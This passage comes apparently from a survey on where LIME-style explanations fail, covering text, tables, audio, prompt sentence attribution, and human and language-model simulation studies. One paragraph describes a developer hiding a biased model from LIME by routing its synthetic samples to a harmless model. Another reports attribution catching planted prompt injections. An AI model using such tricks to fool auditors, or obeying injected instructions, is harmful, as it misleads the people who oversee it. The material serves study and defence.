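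Length is a borderline case. If a score is proportional to the number of distinct words, each word in a review with 200 distinct words gets 1/200 of the total. The full set of weights expresses the signal exactly, but a user who sees only the top ten gets an arbitrary selection of equally weighted words. Exclamation marks are harder to detect because LIME's default features don't include them. Like the capitals in the restaurant review, their effect can be absorbed into the surrogate's constant. An explanation of a classifier that detects fake hotel reviews by their style could reveal just as little about what the model uses.

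Sokol and Flach suggest using groups of neighbouring words as features, which would let LIME remove "not good" as a unit. Removing the phrase would show that it matters, but not whether the same words in another order would have the same effect.

### A threshold inside a range

In tables, LIME's default ranges can hide the point where a prediction changes. Suppose a lender's classifier approves everyone who earns more than 40,000 a year and refuses everyone else. LIME's four income ranges are below 20,000, 20,000 to 30,000, 30,000 to 50,000 and above 50,000. One applicant earns 38,000 and another earns 42,000. Only the second gets the loan, but both incomes are in the third range, so the two applicants have the same interpretable features.

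Garreau and von Luxburg derived the weight LIME gives a column when the model adds up separate effects of its columns. The weight is the model's average output when the value is in the row's own range, minus its average output over the other ranges. If the row's value is in the third range and half the samples from that range exceed 40,000, the first average is 0.5. The outputs for the other three ranges are 0, 0 and 1, which average 0.33, so the weight is 0.17, whatever the kernel width.

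| Applicant's income | Model's output | Weight with an edge at 50,000 | Weight with that edge moved to 40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38,000 | 0 | +0.17 | −0.33 |
| 42,000 | 1 | +0.17 | +1.00 |

According to LIME, the refused applicant's income counted in favour of approval. Moving the edge of one range to the threshold corrects the sign, but this requires knowing the threshold. The low R² is a warning sign in this example, at only 0.02 for the original ranges with equally weighted samples.

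Much of the problem arises because LIME reduces the ranges to a single on/off feature. When LIME switches the third range off, it groups incomes below 30,000, which the classifier refuses, with incomes above 50,000, which the classifier approves. Sokol and Flach point out that merging ranges this way can discard a decision boundary that the ranges had captured.

This can happen even with a perfectly linear model. Garreau and von Luxburg generated ten columns with values spread evenly between −10 and 10, and explained a row near the middle. LIME gave the columns clear weights when it split each one into four ranges, but weights close to zero when it split each one into five. The middle range of five has an average value of 0, and so do the other four combined, so the model's average output is the same for both, however steep its slope.

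Range features can also get high weights where the model is flat. In another experiment, Garreau and von Luxburg used a decision tree on two columns that had a single bump and was flat elsewhere. Rows far from the bump still got a high weight for the first column if their value in that column fell in the same range as the bump. They expect such artefacts to be rarer in tables with many columns, where fewer regions line up with a given row.

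Sokol and Flach propose letting a decision tree choose the ranges. They compared trees with quartile ranges on four data sets, measuring how uniform the outcomes were within each block of the table. On house prices, the tree's blocks were more uniform than the 441 quartile blocks once it had 80 of them. On diabetes data, the tree needed 224 blocks to beat 428 quartile blocks. But they used the recorded outcomes instead of a model's predictions, so the experiment shows that trees find useful thresholds but doesn't show that explanations built on them are more accurate.

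### Correlated columns

Sampling each column separately creates a different problem when columns carry the same information. Suppose a table records height in both centimetres and inches. One model uses only the centimetres, another only the inches, and a third averages the two after converting the units. All three give the same prediction on every real row, but LIME credits the first column for the first model, the second column for the second, and splits the credit for the third. Each explanation describes its model correctly. But a user who wants to know how much height matters has to recognise that both columns measure it. With enough duplicate columns, each one's share of the credit could be too small for it to appear in the explanation.

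Salih, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues (2023), in *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, argue that correlation also makes the weights hard to interpret. A linear weight describes the effect of changing one column while the others stay fixed, which may never happen in real data. They trained four models on ten variables from 1,500 people to recognise who had had a heart attack. The models had similar accuracy, but for one person LIME treated alcohol consumption as evidence for a heart attack in two of them and as evidence against it in the other two.

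Models can reach similar accuracy in different ways, so this disagreement doesn't prove that LIME was wrong. Salih and colleagues also didn't vary the correlation to see whether it caused the reversal, and their second case study, on airline passengers, used SHAP. But their example does show that an explanation of one model is weak evidence about heart attacks themselves.

Independent sampling also produces rows that could not exist, such as a person who is both 180 centimetres and 50 inches tall. The lecture slides *LIME Pitfalls*, from Interpretable Machine Learning, describe how a dishonest developer could exploit this. A detector checks whether each row looks real, then sends real applicants to a biased model and LIME's artificial rows to a harmless one. The explanation then describes the harmless model, because LIME hardly ever queries the biased one.

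Short explanations lose information too. In a credit example from the same slides, a random forest gave one applicant a probability of 0.143. A linear surrogate with three features gave 0.283, almost twice as high. A more flexible surrogate with all nine features gave 0.148, but a reader would have to follow nine curves to understand it.

### Local detail under a global pattern

LIME can give a column the wrong weight, even when the column has its own feature, if the column affects predictions only in a small region. Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretablity*, distinguish features that influence predictions everywhere from those that matter only in small areas. In a decision tree, the first kind tends to appear near the root and the second near the leaves. LIME samples the whole table, so the effects of the first kind can hide those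 of the second.

They first trained a random forest to separate two interlocking crescents of points. LIME's surrogates for three widely separated points had boundaries with similar slopes, although the forest's boundary ran in a different direction near each point. The surrogates reflected the overall shape of the data.

Laugel and colleagues then tested surrogates on fresh points in a ball around each row, with a radius of 5 percent of the distance to the farthest row. This is a stricter test than LIME's usual R², which includes distant samples. The AUCs below measure how well the surrogate predicts the forest's decisions. The alternative method finds the nearest point that the forest classifies differently and samples around it.

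| Data set | LIME, default kernel | LIME, narrower kernel | Samples around the nearest boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Credit default | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Online news | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Tennis matches | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

The narrower kernel, tuned separately for each data set, gained at most 0.03 and did slightly worse on tennis. Sampling in a better place gained 0.10 to 0.18 over the default. The columns already contained the signal, so this failure came from the sampling, not from missing features. But an explanation sampled this way describes the nearest boundary, which helps someone who wants to change a decision more than someone whose row is far from any boundary.

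### Frequency and rhythm in recordings

For a recording or a sensor log, the obvious features are stretches of time. They work well for a cough or a sudden spike, but a steady tone has no particular location in time. In a constructed example, a one-second recording contains two equally strong tones, at 50 and 120 hertz (cycles per second). LIME divides the recording into ten equal segments and replaces masked ones with silence.

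One classifier outputs the strength of the 50-hertz tone, and the other outputs the total power regardless of pitch, each as a share of its value in the original. Each segment contains a whole number of cycles of both tones, so silencing one segment removes exactly a tenth of either quantity.

| Interpretable feature | Weight, 50-hertz classifier | Weight, power classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the ten time segments | 0.10 | 0.10 |
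| Frequency band around 50 hertz | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Frequency band around 120 hertz | 0 | 0.50 |

With time segments, both explanations are ten equal bars with an R² of 1, and neither shows anything about pitch. With frequency bands, the explanations differ, as they should. But they would be identical again if the recording contained only the 50-hertz tone, because removing its band would reduce both outputs to zero and LIME never moves a tone to another pitch.

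Rhythm depends on the gaps between events, so masking an event can create the pattern that a classifier detects. Suppose a heart monitor outputs 1 if the gaps between beats are unequal and 0 otherwise. It outputs 0 for a recording of four evenly spaced beats. Masking the second or third beat leaves one long gap and one short one, which changes the output to 1. With all 16 masking patterns weighted equally, LIME gives the first and last beats a weight of +0.25 each towards "irregular" and the middle two a weight of zero, even though the recording is regular. The R² is 0.29.

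Phase, the position of a wave within its cycle, is even harder to detect by masking. A system that locates a sound by the delay between two microphones gets the same delay in every stretch that remains after masking. Silencing a segment also makes a click if the segment doesn't end at a quiet moment, and a real classifier may respond to the click, as an image classifier may respond to the edges of a grey patch.

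### Sentences removed from a prompt

Language models brought the same technique to a new kind of input. A model often answers a question from documents in its prompt, and a user may want to know which passages led to the answer. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, remove random sets of sentences, record the probability p that the model would still give its original answer, and fit a sparse linear surrogate to

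log(p / (1 − p))

This scale has no upper or lower limit, which suits a linear model better than a probability does. Each sentence has a one-half chance of staying in each sample, and all samples count equally. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe the method as roughly LIME without the proximity kernel.

In one example, the context had 98 sentences about Antarctica, and the surrogate needed only 32 samples. Two sentences accounted for most of the answer, and the effect of removing both was about the sum of the effects of removing each one alone. This small number of samples is enough because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences.

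Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the surrogates by comparing the predicted and actual order of the probabilities for new random removals. They used up to 1,000 examples from each of three data sets, two of questions and one of news summaries. The surrogates predicted the effects well and generally matched or beat methods based on attention, gradients and similarity of meaning. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) likewise reports that linear surrogates often predict the effects of removals faithfully. Sentences therefore suit a linear surrogate much better than photograph segments often do.

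A linear surrogate works less well with words as features than with sentences. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues used single words on another set of questions, the surrogate's predictions were less accurate. They suggest that an answer may depend on many words at once, or that words depend on each other more than sentences do. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) compared how different language models respond when text is removed from the same yes/no questions. The median agreement between models was 0.451 for sentences and 0.168 for words. This suggests that the effects of single words are specific to each model, though it doesn't measure how well a linear surrogate fits.

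The method does very well when the cause is a planted sentence. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in a document to take control of the model's answer. For one attack, the injected text had the highest score in 90 of 91 successful cases. For hand-written injections, it had the highest score in 90 percent of cases, though there were only 20 examples. In one apparent miss, a model refused to summarise an article about a town, and the surrogate ranked a sentence about a protester who set himself on fire above the planted attack. The model also refused without the attack, so the surrogate had identified the real cause.

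Repeated information is harder for a linear surrogate to capture. If any one of m sentences is enough to produce an answer, removing a single sentence doesn't change it. With outputs of 1 and 0 and no regularization penalty, the surrogate gives each sentence a weight of 1/2ᵐ⁻¹, which is 0.5 for two copies and 0.06 for five. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect linear surrogates to fail here. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) tested this by duplicating instructions in prompts, as templates and agent software often do, and found structural failures in methods that score each part by its separate effect.

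Part of an answer can also depend on the prompt indirectly, through an earlier part of the answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The surrogate can trace the first sentence to the document. It may find no source for the second, because the model can work out the age from the sentence it has just written.

### Answers the model already knew

A low score is ambiguous when the model may have known the answer before reading the prompt. In one of Cohen-Wang and colleagues' random examples, the question was which party the politician Robert Askin represented, and the context was an encyclopedia article. The highest-scoring sentence got only 0.039, so removing it would lower the odds of the answer by about 4 percent. In a question about the musician Steven Wilson, the top score was 1.82, which corresponds to a factor of about six in the odds.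 The low score for Askin could mean that the model remembered his party from its training or that the article gave it in several places.

*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) argues that current methods can't distinguish a passage the model didn't need from one that was irrelevant. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a probe trained to recognise whether an answer came from the context or from stored knowledge. When either source was enough, the probe attributed 87.1 percent of answers to the context. If the probe is right, models often use passages they don't need. Removing a passage tests whether the model needed it, so a passage the model used can get a low score.

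LIME has the same difficulty with format and position as with word order. Removing sentences never turns a list into a paragraph or moves the last document to the front. It does move later sentences closer to the beginning, so an effect of position could appear as weight on unrelated earlier sentences.

The amount of text can also affect a model's answers. Cohen-Wang and colleagues improved answers by keeping only the highest-scoring sentences and asking again, and they suggest that irrelevant material had interfered the first time. If a hundred irrelevant sentences each make an answer slightly worse, a sparse surrogate will tend to set all their weights to zero and miss their combined effect. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how few queries are enough to estimate the effect of removing each part. Needing fewer queries would allow finer features, but the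 estimates would still measure only the effects of removing text.

### Which tasks carry the risk

The table lists the task properties that make a missed signal more or less likely, with the evidence for each. For some properties, the only evidence is a calculation.

| Property of the task | Risk | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The signal belongs to the whole input, such as tint, pitch or style | Higher | Calculations for the sepia photograph and the two tones; the nearest measurement is Zhou and colleagues' test with local artefacts such as blur and hue, where LIME put 49 percent of its attribution in the right area |
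| Arrangement matters, such as word order or rhythm | Higher | Calculations for "not good", using Mardaoui and Garreau's formulas, and for the four heartbeats |
| Features interact or repeat each other | Higher | Cohen-Wang and colleagues found less accurate predictions for words than for sentences; duplicated instructions caused failures in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* |
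| The signal is a fine detail or acts only in a small region | Higher | Laugel and colleagues raised agreement near the row from 0.67 to 0.85 on credit data by sampling elsewhere |
| The absence of something decides | Higher | Mardaoui and Garreau showed that LIME's samples never contain a word that the text lacks |
| The features don't suit the signal | Higher | Five ranges instead of four erased a linear model's weights in Garreau and von Luxburg's test; Telnoff and colleagues saw document codes drop far down the ranking with colour-based segments |
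| The model could answer without the input | Higher | *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* found that a low score can mean either "not needed" or "irrelevant" |
| The signal is one part that LIME can remove cleanly | Lower | Ribeiro and colleagues recovered over 90 percent of the words used by simple models; Cohen-Wang and colleagues ranked the injected text first in 90 of 91 cases |
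| A few parts matter and their effects add up | Lower | 32 samples were enough for a context of 98 sentences in Cohen-Wang and colleagues' example |

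## Experiments with text and tables: can people predict the model?

Even when LIME's features can express what a model uses, a person may learn nothing from the explanation. Researchers measure what people learn with a simulation test. Participants study some of a model's predictions together with explanations, then predict the model's output on inputs whose explanations they have not seen. If the explanations leave out what the model uses, participants should do no better than if they had seen only the predictions. But people can also fail the test for other reasons, so a poor result does not by itself show that the explanations left something out.

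### How to run a fair simulation test

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed a test with two versions that later researchers have adapted. In the forward version, participants study 16 examples with the true label and the model's prediction, then predict the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs. They then study the same 16 examples with explanations and predict the outputs for the same new inputs again. In the counterfactual version, participants see an input and the model's prediction for it, then predict the model's output for an altered copy. They then repeat the task with an explanation of the model's prediction for the original input. Both versions measure how much participants' accuracy changes between the two rounds.

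The design has four controls. One is that participants never have to predict the model's output for an input they have seen explained. LIME's output includes the surrogate's estimate, which would often reveal the answer. Three earlier studies had used the same inputs for explanation and testing. Another control is a round without explanations, since people can learn a good deal from examples alone.

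The third control deals with participants who ignore the model and solve its task themselves. Hase and Bansal's film-review classifier classified about 81 percent of reviews correctly. On an ordinary sample of reviews, a participant who always recognised the true sentiment would predict the classifier's output about 81 percent of the time without knowing anything about it. Hase and Bansal chose inputs so that the model was wrong on half of them, which lowers this strategy's score to 50 percent. Finally, participants have to answer every question. If they could skip some, a method that explains only a few easy cases would look better than it is.

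Participants see the same material twice, so they might improve through practice. A group that repeated the test without explanations would have shown how much practice helped. It probably mattered little, though, since accuracy barely changed with several of the methods tested.

### Incomes and film reviews

Hase and Bansal recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics, and collected 2,166 responses. One model used a table of personal data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The other predicted whether a one-sentence film review was positive. Each LIME explanation listed five features and their weights, plus the constant and the total.

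They compared LIME with three other methods. Anchor gives a rule that almost guarantees the prediction, Prototype shows a similar known case, and Decision Boundary changes the input step by step until the prediction flips. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, with 95 percent confidence intervals. Before seeing explanations, participants averaged 70.7 percent accuracy on incomes and 62.7 percent on reviews.

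| Explanation | Incomes | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +11.25 (2.4 to 20.1) | +0.99 (−8.6 to 10.6) |
| Anchor | +5.01 (−3.6 to 13.6) | +1.71 (−7.7 to 11.1) |
| Prototype | +1.68 (−8.4 to 11.8) | +3.68 (−6.0 to 13.4) |
| Decision Boundary | +5.27 (−4.8 to 15.4) | −1.93 (−15.2 to 11.3) |
| All four together | +0.33 (−10.0 to 10.6) | +3.80 (−7.3 to 14.9) |

LIME's gain on the income data is the only statistically significant result in the table (p = .014). Its effect on film reviews is indistinguishable from zero (p = .834).

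The data are too thin to conclude that LIME works for tables and fails for text. The two gains differ by about 10 points, and if we treat them as independent, the interval for the difference runs from roughly −3 to 23. The income result also needs caution, because with ten comparisons and no real effects, there would still be about a 13 percent chance of at least one p-value of .014 or lower. Participants who saw LIME together with the other three explanations gained almost nothing on incomes, either because the extra material distracted them or because LIME's result was partly luck.

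Participants also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed the reasons for a prediction. LIME had the highest average rating in both tasks, 5.36 for incomes and 4.78 for reviews, although it hardly helped people predict the review classifier. In the counterfactual test, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and 5.2 points for reviews, and between −2.6 and 5.3 for incomes. These intervals don't rule out a modest relationship between ratings and accuracy, but Hase and Bansal found no evidence of one. Knab and colleagues note that many papers proposing variants of LIME rely on surveys in which people rate the explanations, so this result weakens much of the evidence for those variants.

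### Why LIME may not have helped with the reviews

Missing features are one possible cause, and one of Hase and Bansal's examples shows how they could matter. The classifier judged this review positive: "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events." An altered copy replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", "rich" with "vibrant" and "human" with "devoid", and the classifier judged it negative. LIME's explanation of the original had a constant of 0.91 and five words with weights smaller than 0.04, so nothing in it suggested that the prediction might flip. Across all the methods, only 7 of 13 responses were correct.

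LIME's weights may have been accurate, although Hase and Bansal conclude that LIME failed to identify the words the prediction needed. The weights estimate the effect of removing a word, and the classifier may well have stayed positive without "human". The altered copy also introduced new words, such as "devoid", which LIME couldn't weight. If "devoid" flipped the prediction, the small weights were correct and participants still had no way to predict the result. Changing one word at a time would show which change flipped the prediction.

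LIME seemed to help when the altered copy kept the important words. For "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two", LIME gave positive weights to "funny" and "moment" and a weight of −0.23 to "sucks". The copy kept "funny" and "moment" but replaced "sucks" with "bothers". Among the participants who saw LIME or Prototype explanations, correct answers rose from three out of six to five out of six.

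LIME's samples are closer to the inputs in the counterfactual test for tables than for text. Hase and Bansal altered a row by giving one to three columns new values, much as LIME does. This could explain part of the better result on incomes, even if people understand words and columns equally well.

Memory is another possible cause. Participants couldn't look back at the explained examples while predicting, and some reported trouble remembering what they had learned. Learning from examples is also harder with reviews than with tables. Every person in the income data has the same columns, so a weight for education in one example is relevant to all the others. Sixteen reviews with five weighted words each cover at most 80 different words, and most of those probably never appeared in the test reviews, so even perfect explanations might not have helped much.

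Participants also knew beforehand that "funny" is praise. An explanation that confirms this adds nothing, whether or not it is accurate, even if the experiment balances right and wrong predictions.

The sample was also small. The 39 completed or partly completed tests were split across ten combinations of task and method, so each result rests on about four people. The interval for LIME on film reviews includes a gain of 10 points, which would be a useful improvement. The experiment therefore can't show whether LIME failed on that task, let alone whether missing features caused the failure.

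### Editing hotel reviews to fool a classifier

*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) reduced several of these problems. It used classifiers that distinguish genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. People are right only about 60 percent of the time on this task, so participants had few useful ideas of their own about which words mattered. One classifier was 89.8 percent accurate and was based on BERT, a neural language model that interprets each word in the context of the others.

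The 173 participants, recruited online, first guessed whether the classifier would call a review genuine or fake. They then had three minutes to edit the review to make the classifier less confident and, if possible, change its answer. They saw the new prediction after each edit, so they could test their ideas. They weren't allowed to change the guest's experience. For example, they could replace "My husband and I" with "We", but they couldn't turn a pleasant stay into an unpleasant one.

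During training, most groups also saw highlights on the words that an attribution method rated as important. The test reviews had no highlights. To make remembering easier, Arora and colleagues placed one test review after every two training reviews, for a total of 20 training and 10 test reviews.

The table gives BERT's results in percent, with 95 percent intervals for the last column. The bottom two rows concern a simpler model that Arora and colleagues trained to imitate BERT.

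| Explanation during training | Correct guesses | Predictions flipped in training | Predictions flipped at test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1 | 15.0 | 12.4 (7.6 to 18.1) |
| LIME | 56.4 | 14.4 | 7.7 (4.4 to 11.3) |
| Integrated Gradients | 56.6 | 23.6 | 13.6 (8.2 to 19.3) |
| Highlights from the imitation model | 60.5 | 32.2 | 21.3 (15.7 to 27.4) |
| The same highlights and a list of 40 words | 55.7 | 40.6 | 31.6 (23.2 to 40.8) |

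LIME helped with neither task. Participants who had trained with it flipped fewer predictions at test than those who had seen no explanations, but the difference is within the margin of error. After adjusting for the different sets of reviews, Arora and colleagues estimate the difference at −4.4 points, with an interval from −12.5 to 3.7.

Participants paid attention to the highlights. Random choice would have put about 20 percent of their edits in the most strongly highlighted fifth of the words. With LIME, 67.2 percent of first substitutions were in that fifth, compared with 50.8 percent for Integrated Gradients and 47.1 percent for the imitation model. Yet editing the words LIME highlighted lowered BERT's confidence less than editing those highlighted by the other two methods.

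The way LIME samples text may be part of the reason. A weight averaged over reviews with many words missing may be a poor guide to what happens when someone replaces one word in an otherwise intact review. Arora and colleagues didn't test this possibility.

### A missing signal or a badly conveyed one?

Despite these results, the imitation model gives good reason to doubt that BERT relied on something that individual words don't show, such as their order or the style of the review. To build it, Arora and colleagues collected 13,700 more hotel reviews, recorded BERT's prediction for each, and trained a linear model to reproduce those predictions from the words alone. The linear model agreed with BERT on 88.2 percent of the reviews. Unlike a LIME surrogate, it gives each word a single weight that applies to every review.

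The 88.2 percent agreement is only suggestive by itself. If BERT had classified nearly all of these reviews as genuine, a model that always predicted "genuine" would also have agreed with it most of the time. The editing experiment is stronger evidence because it measured how BERT's predictions responded to changes in its input. Participants who had seen the imitation model's 20 strongest words for each class flipped 31.6 percent of the predictions at test, when they could no longer see the list or the highlights. The adjusted gain over no explanation was 18.7 points, with an interval from 10.8 to 26.6. About one in five of their edits used a word from the list.

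The imitation model's highlights without the word list allow an even more direct comparison with LIME. Both groups saw coloured words in the same reviews and interface, and only the weights behind the colours differed. At test, participants who had seen the imitation model's highlights flipped 21.3 percent of the predictions, compared with 7.7 percent for those who had seen LIME's. Both methods used words as features, so the features can't explain this gap.

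A missing signal and a badly conveyed one are therefore different problems, though in both cases the explanation doesn't help the user. A missing signal requires new features. The right weights on the existing features would express a badly conveyed signal, but the user gets different weights, sees too few of them, or can't work out how to apply them to new inputs. One way to tell the two problems apart is to look for any model that uses the same features and predicts the original model's outputs on new inputs. If one exists, editing the features it relies on most will show whether the original model responds to them.

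The hotel reviews probably involved some of each problem. The imitation model disagreed with BERT on about one review in eight, and word order or style may have mattered in those cases. Participants could also add words from the word list that a given review didn't contain, and LIME could never have highlighted those. But words clearly predicted much of BERT's output, and LIME's explanations failed to convey that relationship.

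This would not have shown up in the share of correct guesses, which stayed close to 57 percent for every group, including the one with the word list, which was easily the best at flipping predictions. Arora and colleagues also ran the experiment with a logistic regression that only adds up weighted word counts. Participants who saw its actual weights guessed 54.5 percent of its predictions correctly, compared with 53.1 percent for those who saw none, which is not a significant difference. The weights were the whole model, so that explanation cannot have left out a signal. Failure in a simulation test is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is missing a signal.

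Predicting a linear model's output means adding up the weights of all the words in a review, which few people can do in their heads. Arora and colleagues cite a study of property prices in which people could simulate a linear model with two features but not one with eight. Lowering the model's confidence by editing the review is easier because people only need to know which way a few words push the prediction. With the logistic regression, participants who had trained with the weights lowered its confidence by 8.9 points at test, compared with 5.9 for those who had not. An editing test can therefore detect partial knowledge that a simulation test misses.

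### What people remember when LIME is gone

*CoAX* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), a newer experiment with tabular data, measured how much people retain. It asked 335 people to predict the outputs of models that used only five columns. LIME supplied the explanations for the income and wine-quality data. In each of two sessions, participants practised on ten examples with feedback, then predicted new cases both with and without an explanation shown. The table shows the percentage they predicted correctly when the explanations gave weights for and against each class.

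| | Incomes | Wine quality |
|---|---|---|
| Never saw LIME | 68.4 | 61.3 |
| Practised with LIME, hidden at test | 79.7 | 66.7 |
| Practised with LIME, shown at test | 85.8 | 83.8 |

On the income data, people who had practised with LIME scored 11.3 points higher once the explanations were removed than people in the group without explanations. Hase and Bansal had measured almost exactly the same gain on the same kind of data, which makes it more plausible that their result was real. However, the difference was not statistically significant. Rawshan and colleagues assigned only about a seventh of the participants to the group without explanations and divided them among three data sets, so the comparison group for incomes had about 16 people. On the wine data, the gain was smaller and also not significant.

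Participants did much better when LIME was on the screen, but those scores don't measure understanding. In an earlier round of 20 interviews, everyone who saw weights for and against a class eventually settled on comparing the total length of the bars on each side. This gives the surrogate's answer without any knowledge of wine or the model. On wine quality, accuracy fell by 17 points when the bars were gone, so a study that showed explanations during the test would have made LIME look very successful.

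Rawshan and colleagues also fitted models of human reasoning to the participants' answers to infer their strategies. Once the weights were no longer shown, only 32 to 65 percent of sessions, depending on the data set, still matched the strategy of adding up influences. In the rest, people seemed to rely on a few columns that they associated with one answer or the other. If people forget this much with five columns, forgetting is a serious alternative explanation for the weak results on text.

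One way to ease the burden is to give people less to remember. The success of Arora and colleagues' word list suggests that a single description of the whole model may work better than many local ones. In *Rules or Weights?*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) chose whole-model explanations because, they argued, people tend to apply the same rules everywhere instead of forming new ones for each case. In their study of 340 people, weights helped most with predicting wine quality, where the relationships were fairly linear, and decision trees helped most with identifying poisonous mushrooms, where the relationships were less linear. Participants found the trees harder to use from memory than the weights. The study didn't compare either with LIME, so it can't show that whole-model explanations are better than LIME's local ones.

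### When the highlight is right and people still fail

In all these experiments, LIME's errors could have contributed to people's mistakes. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, removed that possibility by simulating both the classifier and the explanations. They showed 200 people line graphs with a highlighted stretch. The class depended on whether that stretch contained an added peak or valley, which was hard to spot without the highlight because the rest of the line also went up and down. For some groups, they shifted the highlight so that it only partly overlapped the right place.

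| Overlap with the right place | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

With an overlap of 70 percent, participants did little better than guessing, so inaccurate highlights do harm. But accurate highlights were not enough. With a perfect overlap, 23 of 51 participants predicted at least 80 percent of the test cases correctly, while many of the others stayed near 50 percent. Only 14 of the 51 could describe the rule in words. The highlight was visible throughout the test, but it didn't indicate that people should look for a peak or a valley. It conveyed the signal badly despite being accurate, and experiments with images show the same gap between showing where a signal is and showing what it is.

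Many participants didn't notice that they had failed to predict the model. 37 percent still agreed that they understood how the AI worked when the overlap was 55 percent, compared with 59 percent when the highlights were perfect. Participants' ratings of their own understanding were related to how accurately they predicted only in the group with perfect highlights, and even there mostly among those who predicted well. In practice, users can't know whether a highlight is accurate, so feeling that they understand the model is a poor indication that they do.

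This limits what we can learn from *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues, 2026). Naveed and colleagues compared two kinds of explanation for a classifier that detects fake reviews. One was word highlights, produced by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation rather than LIME, and the other was text written by a language model. The 166 participants found the written explanations easier to understand and more persuasive. They were based on the cues people use to judge reviews, such as personal detail and a coherent story. People could prefer such explanations even if the classifier used entirely different cues, and the study didn't test whether anyone could predict the classifier's decisions.

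### Language models in place of participants

Simulation tests with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers now have language models make the predictions. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) used this approach to compare words with sentences as features. A language model answered a question about a passage, and a second model, the judge, tried to predict its answer to another question about the same passage. The explanations came from MExGen, which, like LIME, removes parts of the input and observes how the output changes.

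Naming the most important word changed the judge's accuracy by −1.1 to 0.6 points, depending on the model explained. Naming the most important sentence raised it by 9.9 to 16.9 points. The explained models and the passages were the same, so the size of the features made a large difference to how useful the explanation was. Adding the most important words to the sentence reduced the gain to between 8.1 and 8.9 points. A single word out of context may give too little information about how a model handles a passage, even if removing it has a large effect. It is uncertain whether people would benefit in the same way as the judge.

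Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, give a reason to be careful with such judges. They tested explanations of text classifiers, using LIME to represent word-based attribution, and balanced right and wrong predictions as Hase and Bansal had done. With their main judge, adding LIME explanations to the examples produced a statistically significant but small gain.

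On several data sets, judges who were given only the names of the classes, without explanations or examples, agreed with the classifier more than 70 percent of the time. Always giving the true label would have scored 50 percent, so the judges must have reproduced at least 40 percent of the classifier's mistakes. Presumably, some of the texts that the classifier got wrong also misled the judges. Balancing therefore does not fully control for prior knowledge, and people who make the same mistakes as a classifier could get the same undeserved credit.

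Explanations of all kinds helped most in distinguishing similar emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where the judges had more trouble solving the task themselves. This fits the view that prior knowledge can hide the value of an explanation on easy tasks, such as classifying film reviews. However, Poché and colleagues used judges with at most 15 billion parameters and no step-by-step reasoning. A more capable judge might make better use of LIME's weights.

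## Experiments with images: knowing where the model looks but not what it sees

LIME's best-known success in an experiment with people used photographs of wolves and huskies. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in front of snow and no husky did. The classifier was a logistic regression that took its inputs from an early layer of Google's Inception network. On 60 more photographs, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

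The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten predictions without explanations. Eight were correct, but the classifier labeled a wolf without snow as a husky and a husky in snow as a wolf. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered the questions again.

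Before seeing the explanations, 10 of the 27 students trusted the classifier; afterwards, 3 did. The number who mentioned snow, the background or something equivalent rose from 12 to 25, so at least 13 students noticed the cue only on the second viewing. The increase is large enough that LIME's explanations were probably responsible for much of it. However, there was no control group that looked at the photographs twice without explanations, and some students might have found the cue anyway when thinking about the same two mistakes again.

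The task suited LIME very well because snow fills whole segments and anyone can name it. It also helped that Ribeiro and colleagues turned switched-off segments grey, which removed the snow. Mean-colour fill, now the default, would have turned a snowy segment into a patch of almost the same white, and the classifier might have responded to it much as before.

Even so, the study doesn't show that the students understood the classifier. It responded to light backgrounds as well as snow, and the evaluators accepted either "snow" or "background" as an answer. A student who believed that only snow mattered would probably be wrong about a husky on pale sand. Ribeiro and colleagues didn't ask the students to predict any new outputs.

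### Huskies, leaves and foxes

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, returned to wolves and huskies with a simulation test. They gathered answers from 1,150 people online, of whom 723 passed all the checks for understanding and attention. There were three tasks:

- **Huskies and wolves.** The network judged the animal by its background, as in the original study.
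- **Leaves.** The network told apart two plant families whose leaves have similar shapes, so the difference had to lie in details such as the veins or the edge.
- **Foxes.** A standard ResNet-50 distinguished kit foxes from red foxes, which it often confused.

In the two animal tasks, the network misclassified half of the images shown, a control for prior knowledge that Hase and Bansal had also used. Each participant studied five examples and predicted the network's output for seven new images, then repeated this twice with new examples. The test images came without explanations, but the latest five examples remained available, so participants had less to remember than in Hase and Bansal's test. Each person saw only one kind of explanation or none, so practice could not favour any method.

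The researchers scored each method by its utility after K examples:

utility(K) = P(ψ_K(x) = f(x)) / P(ψ₀(x) = f(x))

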